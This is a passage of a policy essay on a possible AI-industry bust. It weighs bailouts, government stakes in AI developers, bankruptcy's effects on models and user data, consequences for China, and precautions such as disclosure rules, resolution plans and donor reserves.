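Opposition to a bailout crosses party lines. Horowitz (2026), in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, recalls how the rescues of 2008 and 2009 helped create the conservative Tea Party movement. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, tell Democrats they could build a lasting majority by refusing a bailout. OpenAI's finance chief suggested in 2025 that the government might guarantee loans for chips and data centres, though the company soon backed away from the idea. The People United's *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires*, a campaign letter, says OpenAI has also asked for tax credits and loans and offered the government a stake.

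The case for a rescue is that people might come to depend on AI as they do on banks. Bhardwaj, in *If the AI bubble does burst*, imagines a company that the government can't let collapse because its systems support healthcare, schools and personal finances. Rescuing the banks after 2008 cost British taxpayers about £700 each. Ramzanali replies, in the interview with Hendrix, that nobody has savings in OpenAI or Anthropic, so there could be no equivalent of a bank run. Bhardwaj's example is a good reason to keep essential services going, but the government can do that without saving shareholders. Bankrupt airlines, for example, often keep flying while a court reorganises their debts.

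Some public support would come without a vote. Dayen (2026) argues in *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble* that private equity firms have put AI-related loans into life insurers they own. If an insurer fails, state guaranty funds pay its policyholders, up to a limit. Other insurers pay for this at first, but many states let them deduct the cost from their taxes. The policyholders deserve protection, but the guarantee also lets the insurer's owners take bigger risks. Ramzanali also worries about a "slow bailout" through tax breaks or overpriced government contracts.

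The government can also help a company without spending money. In November Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, citing advice from senior levels of the US government, and the company's shares rose 31% in a day. *AI's First Bailout* (Vighi, 2026) treats this as a rescue. That is an exaggeration, since Nvidia received no public money, but investors may now expect the government to step in again.

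If Congress did give companies money, Ramzanali would want the public to receive something in return, such as shares. President Trump likes the idea of the government owning stakes in AI companies. Kyrylenko (2026), in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, objects that government ownership would concentrate power in Washington. The US government took a stake of about 61% in General Motors in 2009, mostly let management run the company, and eventually lost around $11 billion on the rescue.

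A government that owned shares in an AI developer would also be its regulator and a major customer. Suppose it owned 20% of a company, and delaying a dangerous model would reduce the company's value by $50 billion. Enforcing its own safety rules would reduce the value of the government's stake by $10 billion. The government could also be tempted to use its shares to influence what the company's chatbot said about politics. Holding non-voting shares, with a fixed date for selling them, would reduce both problems.

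Bankruptcy without a rescue could also change who controls a developer's models and data. A court would try to get as much money as possible for creditors, who might prefer to sell a powerful model to the highest bidder rather than the most careful one. Users' conversations could be sold the same way. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, more than two dozen states sued over the sale of its customers' data. A foundation or trust that controlled a developer to protect its mission could lose that control, because creditors' claims rank ahead of shareholders'.

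### What a US bust would mean for China

Chatham House argues that after a bust, American companies would retreat to rich customers and military contracts, leaving poorer countries with cheap Chinese models. China's AI sector would depend less on private investors because it also draws on state investment and subsidies. Chinese suppliers could combine AI with the telecom networks and data centres they already build abroad, and each added layer would make it harder for customers to switch. The United States might respond with tighter export controls, but smuggling would weaken them, and the controls could encourage China to develop its own technology.

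Chatham House presents this as one hypothetical future, and several parts of it are doubtful. The article assumed that language models were reaching a plateau, which the results of 2026 contradict. A bust would leave American cloud companies with spare chips, so they could offer AI to poorer countries more cheaply than before. China's technology shares had already fallen sharply by October, which suggests that its companies aren't well protected from investor sell-offs either. The dot-com crash didn't end American leadership of the internet, and Google and Amazon came out of it with fewer competitors.

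China would gain most where price matters more than having the best model. A ministry in Kenya or Indonesia could still use cheap open-weight models even if the company that made them failed. A fall in American demand for chips would give Nvidia a stronger reason to lobby for sales to China. But a bust would probably help China less at the frontier, where its developers would still be short of advanced chips unless Washington let them buy more.

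### Measures that make sense either way

Governments could require companies to disclose AI-related leases, guarantees and private loans now. Even if the boom continued, disclosure would help investors lend to sound projects at lower interest rates. Governments could also ask the largest developers to plan for their own bankruptcy, as Dodd-Frank requires of big banks. The plan would set out who keeps essential services running, who guards the models and what happens to users' data. It would be useful even if only one company failed, because of a lawsuit or a bad product.

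A legal right of access for outside evaluators would be valuable both in a boom, when models change quickly, and in a bust, when companies have more to hide. Better computer systems for unemployment benefits would help in any recession. Customers should keep copies of their data and test a second supplier, since even a healthy company can raise its prices or withdraw a model.

Safety donors can protect themselves most easily. *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder* calls them "massively overexposed to Anthropic" and advises selling most of their shares as soon as possible. They would miss some gains if the shares kept rising, but in that case they would still have plenty of money. The proceeds could fund several years of grants in advance. A nonprofit that gets 70% of its $10 million budget from AI shareholders would lose $5.25 million a year if those donors cut their giving by three-quarters,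 so a reserve of $10.5 million would cover the shortfall for two years.
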